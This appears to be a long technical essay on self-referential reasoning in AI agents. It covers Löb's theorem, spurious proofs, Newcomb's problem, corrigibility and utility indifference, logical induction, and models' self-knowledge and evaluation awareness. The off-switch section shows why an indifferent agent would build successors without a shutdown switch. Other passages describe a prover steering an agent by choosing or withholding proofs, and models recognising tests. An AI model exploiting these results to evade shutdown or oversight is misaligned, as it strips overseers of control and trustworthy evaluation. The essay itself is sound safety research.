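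One commenter thought the reasoning was sane. An agent that crosses must have proved that it is consistent, and only an inconsistent reasoner can prove that, so the agent had better not cross. The post's author replied with an example from chess. A player who judges a move by thinking "I would have to be mad to play that, so the rest of my game would be terrible" may avoid a good move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it. The author's argument seems better to me, though the author allows that the bridge may be too hard a test for any theory.

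Some agents avoid this difficulty because they never compare options. The program at the dam opens the gates to n centimetres once it has a proof of Safe(n), without considering what any other setting would do. Fallenstein made this point about such agents in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, and also showed that the problem returns if the agent has a default action and departs from it only on a proof that another action is better. A dam program that keeps today's setting unless it can prove that another would store more water is exposed to the problem. By the same reasoning, so is a company that lets a model replace its own code whenever the model proves that the new version would score higher.

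### A prover that returns only valid proofs

Mathematicians can use a prover they do not trust, because a kernel checks everything it returns. Slepnev (2012) showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that checking proofs is not enough to make somebody else's prover safe for an agent to use.

Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a search program, Q. If the proof validly shows that some action brings a certain sum and that doing anything else brings no more, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own means. Suppose action 1 brings $5 and anything else brings $10. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 it gets $5, and if it does not, it gets at most $5". In Slepnev's example, Q looks for a proof of X and returns it. If X is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and X is true because the agent has taken action 1. This reasoning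 can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent checks the proof, finds no error, and ends up with $5.

If the programmers replace Q with a program that returns a proof that action 2 brings $10 and that nothing brings more, the agent ends up with $10. That proof is easy to find and as valid as Q's. Both search programs return only correct proofs of true sentences, which a kernel would accept, but the agent's action depends on which program the programmers chose.

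If an outside prover is asked what Slepnev's agent will do, its answer doesn't affect the agent, which never consults it, and any two such provers that find an answer will find the same one. When Q serves as the agent's proof search, Q's own behaviour is part of the problem it is solving. The sentence X is about the agent *as run on Q's output*, and it is true because Q returns a proof of it. Working out what the agent will do therefore requires knowing what Q looks for, in what order, and when it stops searching.

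This failure can happen without anyone intending harm. Slepnev considers a world in which action 2 still brings $10, but only after a long and complicated computation. The proof that action 2 is best becomes long, while the spurious proof for action 1 does not. If the designers of Q made it look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, for efficiency, the agent may take action 1. In another variation, the agent takes the right action because of a spurious proof, so testing the agent would not reveal the fault.

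This particular argument would not apply to a neural network in the role of Q, because nobody can prove that the network finds a proof of X whenever one exists. The network could still influence the agent by withholding a proof, as Alice's AI could. Here that would do more than leave a question open, because the agent would fall back on its other means of deciding.

Slepnev's Q can steer the agent without recognising itself. He wrote X and Q so that each contains a description of the other, which is formal self-reference, but Q runs without any information about its situation. A prover that did recognise that its proofs decide an agent's actions would learn from his result that it can sometimes choose the action by choosing which true statement to prove.

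### Newcomb's problem

An agent could also learn what its unused options lead to by occasionally trying them at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats such exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that learn from experience. Demski and Garrabrant give an example where exploration misleads the agent. You are applying to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing on a random impulse might benefit you, because the interviewer could not have predicted it. But the interviewer would have foreseen a habit of stealing and hired somebody else. The results of random thefts would therefore mislead you about whether stealing as a rule would benefit you.

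The best-known problem about a predictable agent is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that contains $1,000 and an opaque one that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take only that box. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

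| Agent takes | Million is in the box | Opaque box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | $1,000,000 (99%) | $0 (1%) | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news, so its followers use these averages and take one box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe it as the academic standard in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and the agent cannot change that. If the million is there with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for every p, so the causal agent takes both boxes.

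Suppose that the causal agent can rewrite its own decision rule on Monday, and that the predictor studies it on Tuesday. On Monday the prediction has not yet been made, and the agent's code will be one of its causes. If the agent leaves its rule alone, the predictor will probably foresee that it takes both boxes, and the agent can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the opaque box, it can expect $990,000. By its own causal reasoning, it should therefore rewrite itself, and should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so. The causal agent thus lacks *reflective consistency*, the property of an agent that would keep its decision rule when given the chance to replace it.

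With these sums, this holds for any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

However, the causal agent would not become a consistent one-boxer. If another predictor studied it on Sunday, Monday's rewrite cannot affect that prediction, so the agent would want its new self to take both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about two identical agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A programmer should make the agent cooperate if it has not yet been copied, but should make one copy defect if they can alter that copy afterwards.

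Evidential decision theory gives the profitable answer to Newcomb's problem but fails on other problems. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that invests in a company and sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, may send it a message asking for $100 million. He sends the message if and only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But paying has no effect on the scandal, and an agent that pays gets the message 99.6 per cent of the time. It loses $100.2 million on average, while an agent that refuses loses $0.6 million. If the evidential agent could consider this in advance, it would also rewrite itself to refuse.

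### Deciding as your earlier self would have wished

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009, in response to Yudkowsky's early work on a similar theory. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. It considers *policies*, which assign an action to every situation it might face, and follows the one with the best average result according to its original beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, the policy "take only the opaque box" scores $990,000, so the agent takes one box, whether or not it had a chance to prepare.

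The agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it already does what its earlier self would have chosen. Demski and colleagues give a short proof for the version that chooses the whole policy at once. For any rewrite, there is a policy without a rewrite that produces the same outward behaviour, and it is just as good if payoffs depend only on behaviour. They find this proof unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in one calculation, which leaves no later self for it to trust. Their main theorem covers the version that makes one choice at a time, and it needs the stronger assumptions described earlier.

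Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a closely related decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. A predictor that has studied the agent has in effect computed the same function, so a different output would change both the prediction and the choice.

An agent that follows UDT sometimes knowingly takes a loss, as in *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. After the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. Causal and evidential agents refuse, and an updateless agent pays. Demski and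 colleagues show that the right answer can depend on how Omega reasons. Suppose the coin is biased and you first see some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what you would do after those same tosses, you should pay if you think the chance of heads is below 10 in 11. If Omega averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the practice tosses.

Defenders of causal decision theory accept that one-boxers end up richer. They usually answer that the predictor has chosen to reward people for leaving $1,000 behind, and that the reward is settled before anyone chooses. Many also hold that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself. The argument from rewriting need not persuade them. They can agree that an agent should bind itself to one box if it can do so before the prediction, and reply that binding turns the later self into an automaton that no longer makes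 a decision. On this view, the causal agent is right to want to rewrite itself on Monday, given its options then, but this doesn't show that taking both boxes on Wednesday is a mistake.

I think this is a fair defence of causal decision theory as an account of rational choice in Newcomb's problem. It is less useful to an engineer, who wants to know what the agent will be like next year. If the engineer proves that a causal agent is safe and then lets it edit its own code, the agent may soon become one that the proof doesn't cover.

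Demski and Garrabrant raise a more practical difficulty for UDT. The theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but a real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all its decisions.

A prover can work on most of this from outside. The theorem about rewriting needs policies, payoffs and a probability distribution, and it covers any agent that meets the definition. Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem also needs a proof system. Its world program runs the agent's code twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to make the agent's choice, so its predictor is perfect. PA can prove from the world program that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. With the chicken rule, the agent cannot prove any other values, so it takes one box. An outside prover can check this argument without being like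 the agent.

If the prover is the agent's proof search, it runs once when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent opens it. The predictor has to reproduce the prover's search order and time limit as well as its logic. Today's neural provers usually make random choices as they write, so the two runs might return different answers. Slepnev's proof would then fail, because it treats them as one function with one value. In the model, the agent also has to find copies of itself in the world program without being told where they are. It does this by proving that some piece of code always gives the same output as its own. That requires a correct copy of its own code, and a network trained further since its programmers made the copy would be searching for an earlier version of itself.

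### The off switch

Reflective consistency is desirable only if people want the agent to keep its rule. If they have made a mistake, they will want to stop or change the agent, and an agent that pursues some goal usually has a reason to prevent this. In the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to state formally what it would take for an agent to allow correction. They required the agent to shut down on request, repair safety measures that break, and preserve its programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as the system evolves.

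An agent normally prefers to keep running because it achieves more that way. Armstrong's idea of *utility indifference* is to offset this preference. If somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent's score rises by exactly enough to match what it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. The agent then gains nothing by guarding the button or by pressing it.

The compensation causes a problem when the agent builds a successor. Suppose a successor without an off switch would produce 100 units of value, and fitting a switch would reduce that by one unit. If somebody presses the button, a successor with a switch stops safely and scores 0. One without a switch keeps running and scores −1,000.

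| Successor | Score if nobody presses | Score if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a switch | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Without a switch | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the switch. However badly a shutdown would go, the compensation makes up the difference, so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If including the switch took no resources, the agent would have no preference. This is why the 2015 paper found that an indifferent agent need not preserve its shutdown behaviour in the agents it creates.

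Later work has looked for conditions under which the idea works. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which the compensation equals what the agent would expect once it reached a state with a button. Such an agent can still gain by avoiding those states or by turning itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests setting the compensation to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

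*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference does produce an agent that obeys shutdown instructions, in a weak sense, if several conditions hold. One is that the agent, including any subagents it has built, must be able to obey at its second decision no matter what it did at its first. The successor without a switch violates this condition. Engineers must therefore secure the conditions by other means, and the problem from 2015 remains open.

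Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a penalty term to the agent's reward. He proves that the agent has an incentive to protect the part of its reward that governs its behaviour after shutdown, which an indifferent agent does not have. He claims that his agent meets all six of his requirements for corrigibility, but the claim depends on three formal conditions, on physical design measures, and on a world that is "friendly to the agent's incentive" to avoid the penalty. Engineers would have to judge whether a real machine meets these conditions, since a kernel cannot check this.

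More recent definitions of the problem are narrower. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for agents that shut down when somebody presses the button and that do not try to prevent or cause the pressing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down, and it requires only that the agent not try to prevent such requests in specified circumstances. It drops the ban on causing requests, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. It also leaves out the requirement to preserve shutdown as the system evolves, which it treats as beyond its scope. These changes make the problem easier to state and perhaps to solve, but a solution would not settle whether an agent's successors can be shut down.

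A prover can work on all these theorems from outside, too. The compensation formula involves scores, probabilities and a button, but no proof system. An outside prover would also be well suited to testing a proposed formula, since it could search for a successor that the formula fails to rule out. A person would still have to define "successor" broadly enough, which would be easy to get wrong.

An honest prover would be no protection inside an indifferent agent. The agent asks for proofs about which successor scores higher, and in the example above, the one without a switch does. It never asks whether the successor can be shut down, because it has no reason to. The engineers could add a rule that the agent may build a successor only with a proof that it keeps its switch. That rule runs into the Löbian obstacle if the successor itself acts on proofs in the same system. It also lets the prover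 block any successor by withholding the proof.

The theorems would mean more to a system that knew it was under such an arrangement. It could work out from the table above that its own score would not suffer if its successors had no switch. To use this result, it would have to know how its designers compute its compensation and that somebody may press a button during the present run, neither of which is in the formula.

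## Logical induction and trust in one's own future beliefs

The agent at the dam, FairBot and the agent choosing between two bills act only on proofs. A FairBot that searches proofs of up to k characters therefore treats an opponent whose cooperation takes k + 1 characters to prove the same way it treats one that defects. A neural network, by contrast, can assign a conjecture a high probability without a proof or a fixed list of axioms. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence about it before any proof is available.

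Ordinary probability theory does not supply that confidence. Let φ be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic. The laws of probability make a sentence at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who is certain of those rules must then already be certain of φ. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from this example and proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet.

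### A market in mathematical sentences

The reasoner is a market. On each day n it gives every sentence φ a price ℙₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, which one can read as a probability. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a *deductive process* gradually proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

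A *trader* is a program that reads the prices up to day n and places orders to buy or sell shares. It must compute its orders in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in an order.

A trader's holdings on day n have a possible value for each way of assigning true and false to sentences that is consistent with what the deductive process has proved by then. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

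The following market fails the test. It has one sentence, "10,403 has a factor other than 1 and itself", which is true because 101 × 103 = 10,403. The price is 50 cents every day, and one trader buys one share a day. The deductive process finds a proof on day 4.

| Day | Shares held | Paid so far | Net worth if the sentence is false | Net worth if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
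| 2 | 2 | $1.00 | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | $1.50 | −$1.50 | +$1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | $2.00 | no longer possible | +$2.00 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | no longer possible | +$5.00 |

The trader never risks more than $1.50, and after day 4 it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. If the price had jumped to $1 on day 4, the trader's net worth would have stayed at $1.50. If the price had stuck at 99 cents, the market would still lose a cent a day to the trader. If the process never proved or refuted the sentence, the losses in the fourth column would grow without limit, so the trader would not count as exploiting the market.

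A market could meet this demand on single sentences by waiting for proofs, but the demand is much stronger for long lists of sentences. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, nobody can prove this in general, and running it on input n takes far longer than n days. Let φₙ be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". A trader could buy a share in φₙ whenever its price on day n is below 99 cents, wait for the program to finish, and repeat. The trader would make at least a cent each time while risking at most $1, so a logical inductor must eventually price φₙ near $1 by day n, long before φₙ is proved. For claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", the price tends to 10 cents, provided that no fast method predicts the digits.

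Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They combine all the polynomial-time traders into one, with a limited budget for each, and set the prices on day n so that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gain therefore never exceeds $1. Suitable prices always exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies only because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices.

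The price of each sentence converges to a limit, which is 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences the process refutes and strictly between 0 and 1 for the rest. No program can compute all these limits. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) trace this kind of difficulty to Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If arithmetic could define a probability function that gave 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood, that function would yield such a formula. When Mercier and colleagues base the probabilities on provability instead of truth, arithmetic can define them, but a computer still cannot calculate them. The inductor gets round this by revising its prices, since a computer can calculate each day's prices but not their limits.

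### Prices about prices

The market is a program, so arithmetic can describe it, and some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices. The *introspection theorem* covers these. Take any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a fast program can write out, any bounds aₙ and bₙ that it can compute, and any margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on each day n:

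- if aₙ + δₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then ℙₙ("aₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ
- if ℙₙ(φₙ) lies below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then ℙₙ("aₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ

Inside the quotation marks, ℙₙ stands for the market's own code, written out as arithmetic. Suppose the price of φ on day 1,000 is 73 cents. If the market has learned the pattern by then, it prices "the market's day-1,000 price for φ is between 70 and 80 cents" near $1, and "it is between 20 and 30 cents" near $0. If the price of φ is instead very close to 70 cents, the theorem gives no guarantee about the first statement's price.

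The gap at the boundary matters for sentences like the liar. Gödel's method gives, for each day n, a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when ℙₙ(χₙ) < 0.5, meaning that the market prices it below 50 cents that day. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and buyers make 60 cents a share. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and sellers keep the 60 cents. A market whose price stayed at least some fixed amount away from 50 cents would therefore lose without limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that ℙₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.5.

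Each χₙ still has a definite truth value. It is true at a price of $0.499999 and false at exactly $0.50. A trader that bought ten shares at any price below $0.50 and sold ten at any other price would always win, whatever price the market set. The continuity rule forbids this strategy. A permitted trader might buy 1,000 × (0.5 − price) shares, which means buying 100 at $0.40, selling 100 at $0.60 and doing nothing at $0.50. The paradox disappears because traders respond to prices with only limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote this condition into the definition, which no market could satisfy without it.

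Once the deductive process has had time to run the market's program up to day n, it proves or refutes χₙ, and the price of χₙ then goes to $1 or $0. If the definition uses 0.8 in place of one half, the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows, and the share of these sentences that turn out true keeps returning close to 80 per cent.

### Trusting tomorrow's price

A proof system runs into the Löbian obstacle when it is used to prove that its own future conclusions are true. For a logical inductor, the weakest form of trust in its future beliefs is that today's price for a sentence equals the price it expects to set later. In symbols, ℙₙ(φₙ) ≈ 𝔼ₙ(ℙ_f(n)(φₙ)), where f(n) is a later day, 𝔼ₙ is an average weighted by today's prices, and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Logical inductors have this property, but it isn't enough to establish trust. *A Formal Approach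 to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives φ a probability of one half today and is sure that its later self will work out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. Its expected later probability is also one half, so it satisfies the equation without trusting its later self.

The *self-trust theorem* rules this out. Roughly, it is

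ℙ_now(φ | ℙ_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the inductor learned that it would later price φ above p, it would price φ at p or more now, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The precise version replaces the sharp condition "the later price exceeds p" with a dial Sₙ, which reads 0 if the later price is at most p, reads 1 if it is above p + δₙ, and rises steadily in between:

𝔼ₙ(𝟙(φₙ) × Sₙ) ≳ p × 𝔼ₙ(Sₙ).

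Here 𝟙(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose φₙ is a claim that a certain gate setting at the dam is safe, p is 0.95, and the dial's average reading under today's prices is 0.2. Then the average of the dial's reading times 𝟙(φₙ) must be at least about 0.19, which is 0.95 times 0.2.

The liar sentence is a counterexample to the sharp version. Let φ be "the later price of φ is below 0.5". If the inductor learns that the later price will be 0.5 or more, it can conclude that φ is false, so it should price φ near zero. With only the dial's reading, it cannot tell whether the later price will be below 0.5, and it has no reason to depart from that price.

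In return, graded belief gives up rules that the twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem uses. If □φ means "the price of φ is above 90 cents", then D2, which lets a reasoner combine a proof of φ → χ with a proof of φ, fails. When the prices of φ → χ and φ are both 91 cents, the laws of probability guarantee only 82 cents for χ. D1 and D3, the steps from □φ to □□φ, hold when a price is well clear of the threshold but can fail close to it. The proof relies on a sentence ψ whose price is close to the threshold. When φ is a plain falsehood, ψ amounts to "my price is not above 90 cents", a relative of χₙ, and its price tends to 90 cents.

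For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1 as n grows, if PA is consistent. An inductor whose deductive process uses only PA also comes to trust ZFC in this sense, although ZFC is stronger, whereas proof-based agents that hand over control by the direct route can trust only weaker systems. The inductor also learns to price "this theory is inconsistent" near $1 for any list of inconsistent theories that a fast program can write out, however long their shortest contradictions are, so it doesn't trust theories indiscriminately. Its price for the full statement "PA is consistent", with no limit on length, settles strictly between $0 and $1.

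In the dam example, an inductor that opens the gates whenever the price of a safety claim is above 95 cents therefore has grounds, though weaker than a proof, to leave a decision to itself on a later day. If each of 100 decisions independently carried a 5 per cent risk of a flood, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be about 0.6 per cent, so a sensible designer would set the threshold far higher. The theorem also concerns only the inductor's own later prices and gives no reason to trust a successor with a different design.

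### Probabilistic truth and reflective oracles

Problems return when beliefs must be exact. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) contains a short proof that a system that gives probability 1 to whatever it proves becomes inconsistent if it also follows the rule "if φ has probability 1, then 'φ has probability 1' has probability 1". The proof uses a sentence λ, defined as "λ does not have probability 1".

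1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the rule, so does "λ has probability 1".
2. That sentence contradicts λ, so "not λ" has probability 1 too. A sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1.
3. So λ does not have probability 1. This is what λ claims, so the system has proved λ.
4. Whatever the system proves has probability 1, so λ has probability 1 after all, a contradiction.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way round this in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". They wanted a language that could describe its own probabilities, as a partial substitute for the truth predicate that Tarski had ruled out. They required that if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, then the sentence "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1. They proved that some consistent assignment of probabilities satisfies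 this for every φ. Under it, the sentence "my probability is below one half" gets exactly one half, since any other value would force its probability to be 1 or 0. The sentence λ gets probability 1, and so do the claims that its probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, yet below 1. No ordinary number meets all these conditions, much as none fit Weaver's endless list of κs.

Reflective oracles deal with programs that predict one another. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. The term does not refer here to an AI system that answers mathematical questions. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano, defines a device that takes a machine M and a number p and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may itself consult the device. If the probability equals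 p exactly, the device may answer at random.

The device can avoid the liar paradox by randomizing its answer. Let T be a machine that queries the device on whether T will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the device answers yes with probability q, T returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the device would always answer yes, and T would never return 1. If 1 − q were below one half, the device would always answer no, and T would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q = 1/2, as in the worked example in Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

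| Construction | What it assigns | "My price (or probability) is below one half" | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inductor | Prices that change daily | Price tends to 0.5 | Yes, for each day |
| Probabilistic truth predicate | One fixed probability per sentence | Exactly 0.5 | No |
| Reflective oracle | Answers about what machines will return | Answers yes half the time | No, though a program can make guesses that eventually settle |

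The oracles let players reason about each other without an infinite regress, as in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also let a predictor take itself into account. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised prediction method that considers an enormous class of programs as explanations of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Its forecasts are harder to compute than the processes it considers, so a world whose events depend on those forecasts can fall outside its class of hypotheses. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) shows that when the predictor and its hypotheses share a reflective oracle, the class includes every hypothesis that a program can build from the predictor's forecasts. The predictor does nearly as well as each of these hypotheses on every sequence, with a shortfall that depends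 on the length of the hypothesis's description.

### Does predicting mathematics bring self-knowledge?

A person or a prover can work through the proofs in *Logical Induction* without any self-knowledge, because the proofs treat the market as an ordinary mathematical object. The inductor, however, has accurate beliefs about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues required only that no fast trader exploit the market's prices. The introspection theorem followed without a separate rule, since a claim about those prices is a claim about what a program outputs. Restricting the inductor to arithmetic does not exclude such claims, because Gödel coding expresses them in arithmetic.

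Even a very strong predictor of mathematics will not necessarily acquire beliefs about itself, because that can depend on what people ask it. Nobody chooses the logical inductor's questions. It covers sentences about its own code because its construction includes every polynomial-time trader, and some of them trade only in those sentences. A prover that works only on prime numbers need never estimate the truth of any sentence about its own code.

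The definition also gives the inductor easy access to its own prices, because traders can see today's prices. A trader can read the price of φ and buy or sell shares in a sentence about that price. A second inductor predicting the first lacks this access. It could learn patterns in the first one's prices, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would have accurate beliefs about them on the day they are set. The inductor's self-knowledge depends partly on its outputs being fed back into its reasoning, and a predictor without this feedback would have to run its own program to find out what it is about to answer.

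The theorems also hold only in the limit. If someone set a logical inductor's price for every sentence about its own code to zero for the first billion days, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in finitely many days. So observing a real system for a finite time cannot show that the introspection theorem applies to it. No one could run the inductor for long, either. To set a day's prices, it tries lists of prices and checks each against every combination of true and false for the traded sentences. For 100 sentences, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

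If a system predicts the behaviour of programs in general, has its own code among them and can see its own outputs, then as it gets better at prediction it also gets better at predicting itself. Even then, it learns little about its circumstances. A logical inductor can learn that the program with a certain code prices φ at 73 cents on day 1,000 without having any information about which computer is running that program or who will read the price.

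## What the provers of 2026 already know about themselves

A logical inductor has to learn about itself from arithmetic, but most systems that prove theorems today are first trained on a large part of the public internet, which contains a great deal about AI systems and the companies that make them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes training on public web pages, other datasets and text that other models wrote, followed by further training to behave as an assistant with the values in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Claude was a general model of this kind when it worked on Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis, and its training text probably covered Löb's theorem, Newcomb's problem and earlier versions of Claude.

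### From language model to prover

Specialised Lean provers usually begin as language models too. According to *Compile to Compress* (2026), developers at first *fine-tuned* these models (trained them further) on large collections of synthetic Lean proofs. Later they added reinforcement learning, which rewards the network when Lean accepts its proof.

The prover and Lean take turns. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a small example, proving b = a from the assumption a = b. The prover receives the assumption and the goal, then writes `exact h.symm`, which reverses the assumed equation. Lean responds that nothing remains to prove, and the exchange contains no information about the prover.

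Specialised provers can be small. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) presents one with 4 billion weights that proves 86.1 per cent of a standard set of competition problems, given 32 attempts at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion weights, proves 82.4 per cent. The smaller network has much less room for general knowledge, but its developers adapted an existing model, so it did not learn from Lean alone.

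Some provers were trained on narrower data. AlphaProof learned from code and mathematical text before it trained on formal proofs. The language model in AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, learned only from synthetic examples, about 100 million of them. Together with a conventional deduction program, it solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. AlphaGeometry is a strong prover trained without general text, but its formal language covers only part of plane geometry and cannot express a theorem about proof systems. It is not established whether anyone has trained a strong prover for mathematics in general without general text. Even training only on Lean's library, Mathlib, would expose a prover to English through its comments and descriptive names.

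### Facts that are not in the prompt

A problem-setter controls the prompt, but a model can also use what it learned in training, which researchers call *out-of-context reasoning*. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one named Pangolin that replies in German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, though the prompt did not mention the language.

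*Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between well-known cities and five unnamed places, one of which was Paris, labelled "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, the distances had noise added, and no single training example revealed the city's identity. With no examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned models consistently beat the baseline when asked which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there. An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 examples in its prompt essentially failed.

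Another task is closer to theorem proving. The researchers gave 19 functions random names such as "rkadzu" and trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of inputs and outputs. The model could often write the definition of a function it had seen only under its random name. It never learned some of the functions, and the method was generally unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex structures. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in every comparison, and both are far weaker than the models that now do research mathematics.

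Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can infer a chatbot's identity from its behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on the names of fictitious chatbots and descriptions of how each behaves, without any sample conversations. When shown replies typical of one chatbot, GPT-4o could name that chatbot in at least one case. A model whose training text describes Claude, and which can see its own replies, has the information it needs to make the same inference about itself. This form of self-location does not require anyone to tell the model what it is.

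### What models can report about themselves

Training can also enable a model to describe its own habits accurately. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options. Although the training contained only the choices, some of the models described themselves as risky when asked. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports the same of models that had learned to write insecure code. Similarly, a prover that reinforcement learning had pushed towards induction might be able to report that it favours induction. That would be a modest self-model of the kind that helps a prover allocate its effort.

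Predicting one's own answer to a new question is harder. *Looking Inward* (2024) tests whether a model can predict some property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter, and compares it with another model trained on the first one's answers. The first model predicted itself better, at least on simple tasks. *Looking Inward* concludes that the model was using facts about itself that its training data alone do not imply, and suggests that it may work out roughly what it would answer and then read off the property. This resembles the advantage that a logical inductor has over a second inductor that tries to predict it. The model's advantage is limited, because a language model cannot run its own program while it answers. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) was built to study this limitation.

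Other tests concern the model's circumstances. The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tests whether models know facts about themselves, recognise text they generated, and can tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models and people largely agree on which conversations look like tests. The signs included evaluation vocabulary, unusual formality and a tool for submitting answers. A theorem-proving environment has most of these features, so hiding the word "test" would do little to stop it looking like one.

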